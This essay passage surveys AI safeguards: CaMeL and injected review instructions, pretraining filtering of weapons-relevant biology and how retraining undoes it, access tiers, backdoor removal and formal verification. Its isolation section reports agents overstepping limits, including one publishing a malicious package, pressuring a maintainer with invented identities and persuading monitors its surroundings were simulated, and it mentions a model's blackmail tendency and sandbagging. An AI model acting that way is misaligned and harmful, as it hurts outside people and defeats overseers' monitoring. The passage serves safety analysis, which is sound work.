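CaMeL also fails to prevent some harms. Suppose a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to praise the product. The quarantined model may obey it, and the user then gets a misleading summary even though the agent followed the plan exactly, violating no policy. CaMeL assumes that the user's request and the privileged model's plan are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a malicious user or a deceptive planner.

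### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A misuse classifier tries to stop a model from passing on what it knows. A developer could try to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology that could help with weapons. Their filter had two stages:

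1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8% of the training documents contained at least two of the terms.
2. A small classifier read those documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. This was crude, because in the last phase of training the classifier would have kept nearly half of those documents. Even so, the researchers saw no loss of general ability, and the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they could not see a list of possible answers.

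The filter is itself a detector, but it works under unusually good conditions. Most authors wrote their documents without thinking about how to evade it, never see its results, and cannot revise their text once training is over. If the filter wrongly flags a document, the developer loses only that document, whereas a student wrongly flagged by an essay detector can lose a degree.

Filtering matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain them and nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think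 getting good training material may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used, with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and it covers only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this. But none of their defenses, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The extra danger may be small when the text is easy to find, since the attacker could read it without the model.

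A newer study gives more reason for doubt. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at other predictions. Retraining on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance, for only about $80 in computing even with the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

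Cost alone does not explain why the two studies had different results. The attack on the language models took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 if an hour on one chip costs $3. The protein models may have recovered because the researchers had the kind of data that was missing, while biology papers may teach a language model the relevant facts less directly. Whatever the reason, filtering makes misuse harder, but how much harder varies a lot from case to case, so it is a weaker guarantee than CaMeL's fixed plan.

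Filtering works even less well on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can suppress precise facts because these come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar difficulty in a later stage of training, where a model learns from sample answers. A Gemini model still tended to blackmail in a contrived test after certain prompts were dropped from the data, but it lost that tendency when the prompts were kept and a different model wrote the answers. A developer may be able to use filtering to keep a model ignorant of virology, but not to prevent it from being deceptive.

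### Restricting who may use a model

A company can also keep a capability but limit who can use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model and connecting the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Anonymous users then could not get the model to reveal that knowledge, however they phrased the question.

The biosecurity group SecureBio divides biology into three levels of access in BioTIER, a test of 542 prompts written by experts. It thinks companies should restrict a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, open other risky topics to verified researchers, and leave the rest open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how much less useful a system can be when it refuses too readily. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the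 figure rose to about 57%.

Restricted access requires a company to know who its users are, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. It also protects only the model the company controls. AISI found that on cybersecurity tasks, two leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Restricting a new model's hacking abilities may therefore delay their wider availability by about half a year. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software.

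Keeping a specialized tool private may also offer less protection as AI improves. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and AISI expects them to get better at it.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal, but the buyer may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares such removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

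Their method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Imagine a program that adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 999 and wraps around at 1,000, as a clock wraps around at 12. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 380 and 450 reliably, the user never enters that sum:

1. The user picks a random number, such as 710.
2. The program adds it to 380, which gives 90, and subtracts it from 450, which gives 740.
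3. The program adds 90 and 740, which gives 830.

The random number cancels out, so the result is correct whenever all three calculations are, which happens about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less. The user never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

A backdoor is harder to handle because an attacker chooses where the errors fall. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this problem for models whose correct answers follow a roughly linear formula. The buyer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the correct answer for the input. Each point by itself is random, so an attacker who has corrupted a small set of inputs will rarely have corrupted either one. The buyer repeats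 the process and takes the median of the estimates.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the buyer can check with a random sample. Second, the correct answers must follow a pattern of a known and fairly simple kind, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the inputs must be spread evenly over their range. The buyer generally has to take this second condition on trust.

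The basic method can require the supplied model to be extremely accurate. For an input of 1,000 numbers, it guarantees an answer within one unit of a clean model's answer only if the supplied model is normally accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit. The attacker can still control the result within that one-unit margin. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a better method for cases where the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and they regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. Good answers to questions in ordinary language do not obviously follow a simple formula, so the approach offers little protection for chatbots at present.

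### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust its author. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program from 2005 that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Its developers proved it correct.

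AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, including 13 million lines of formal mathematics. In October 2026, it reported machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch flaws if developers can prove that there are none. Galois works on verification and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for any flaw that the proof covers, because moving last doesn't help an attacker find a flaw that doesn't exist.

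A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose a developer proves that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returns an empty list has this property too, so the developer must also prove that no items go missing. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar problem at the software company Succinct, where a mistake in the definitions and statements that the proofs relied on made one theorem weaker than intended. Succinct now recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the AI.

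Nobody knows how to write honesty as a formal statement that could be proved. The statement would need mathematical definitions of what a model believes and of when a sentence misleads someone, and researchers who test deception probes struggle to establish what a model believes even in a single case. The proof would also have to account for billions of numbers that were produced by training, not designed by engineers. A developer could prove that the software multiplies these numbers correctly, but the same proof would hold for a dishonest model.

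Verification is more useful for the software around a model. CaMeL's interpreter and policies are ordinary code whose correct behavior can be specified, so a developer could try to prove, for example, that the interpreter never skips a policy check. Such a proof would hold even if both language models were dishonest.

### When isolation fails

A well-designed limit can still fail if it is built wrongly. Developers isolate models from the internet during many hacking tests so that the attacks cannot reach anyone outside. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

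An open connection looks the same as a closed one until something uses it. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the open connection only later. An automated check before each run, such as trying to load a public web page, would probably have exposed the mistake.

Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it says isolation can be only one of several layers of defense. It tested which detectors would have helped once isolation failed. The cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

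At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the problem was the limit's scope. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

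AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but it didn't protect anyone else.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control over internet access, which staff must now justify in each case. It added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. In July, general security monitoring had noticed the agents only because one sent data through an anonymity network. AISI also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Staff check that each task has a legitimate solution, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that their task had none. By October 1, AISI was able to resume most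 of its testing.

The new internet controls work even if nobody recognizes what an agent is doing, but the real-time monitoring still relies on detection. AISI apparently wants both, and an earlier experiment suggests why limits alone may not be enough. AISI had blocked an agent's access to outside networks, apart from a connection to language models, but the agent could still learn from its surroundings. It identified AISI by name and worked out the operator's full name, partly from names in the network settings.

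### Harms that nobody can specify

With a guarantee by design, a developer has to make sure the system is built correctly instead of having to recognize harmful behavior. This is usually easier, because the developer can do the work before any attack and test the result repeatedly. However, these guarantees also make the system less useful. An isolated agent can't download the tools it needs, and a model without knowledge of virology is of little use to a vaccine researcher.

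Guarantees work best when the harm requires something the system can do without, such as a network connection, a payment or a piece of knowledge. They don't work when the harmful act requires the same permissions as the useful one. An assistant needs the same access to write a misleading summary as an accurate one. An agent that does safety research slightly worse than it could uses the same tools as one that does its best, and a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user sends the same kind of messages as one that comforts them.

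Developers can't rule out deception, sabotage and manipulation in advance, because nobody has defined them precisely enough for a program to apply the definitions. People can still recognize many clear cases, so developers have to rely on detection.
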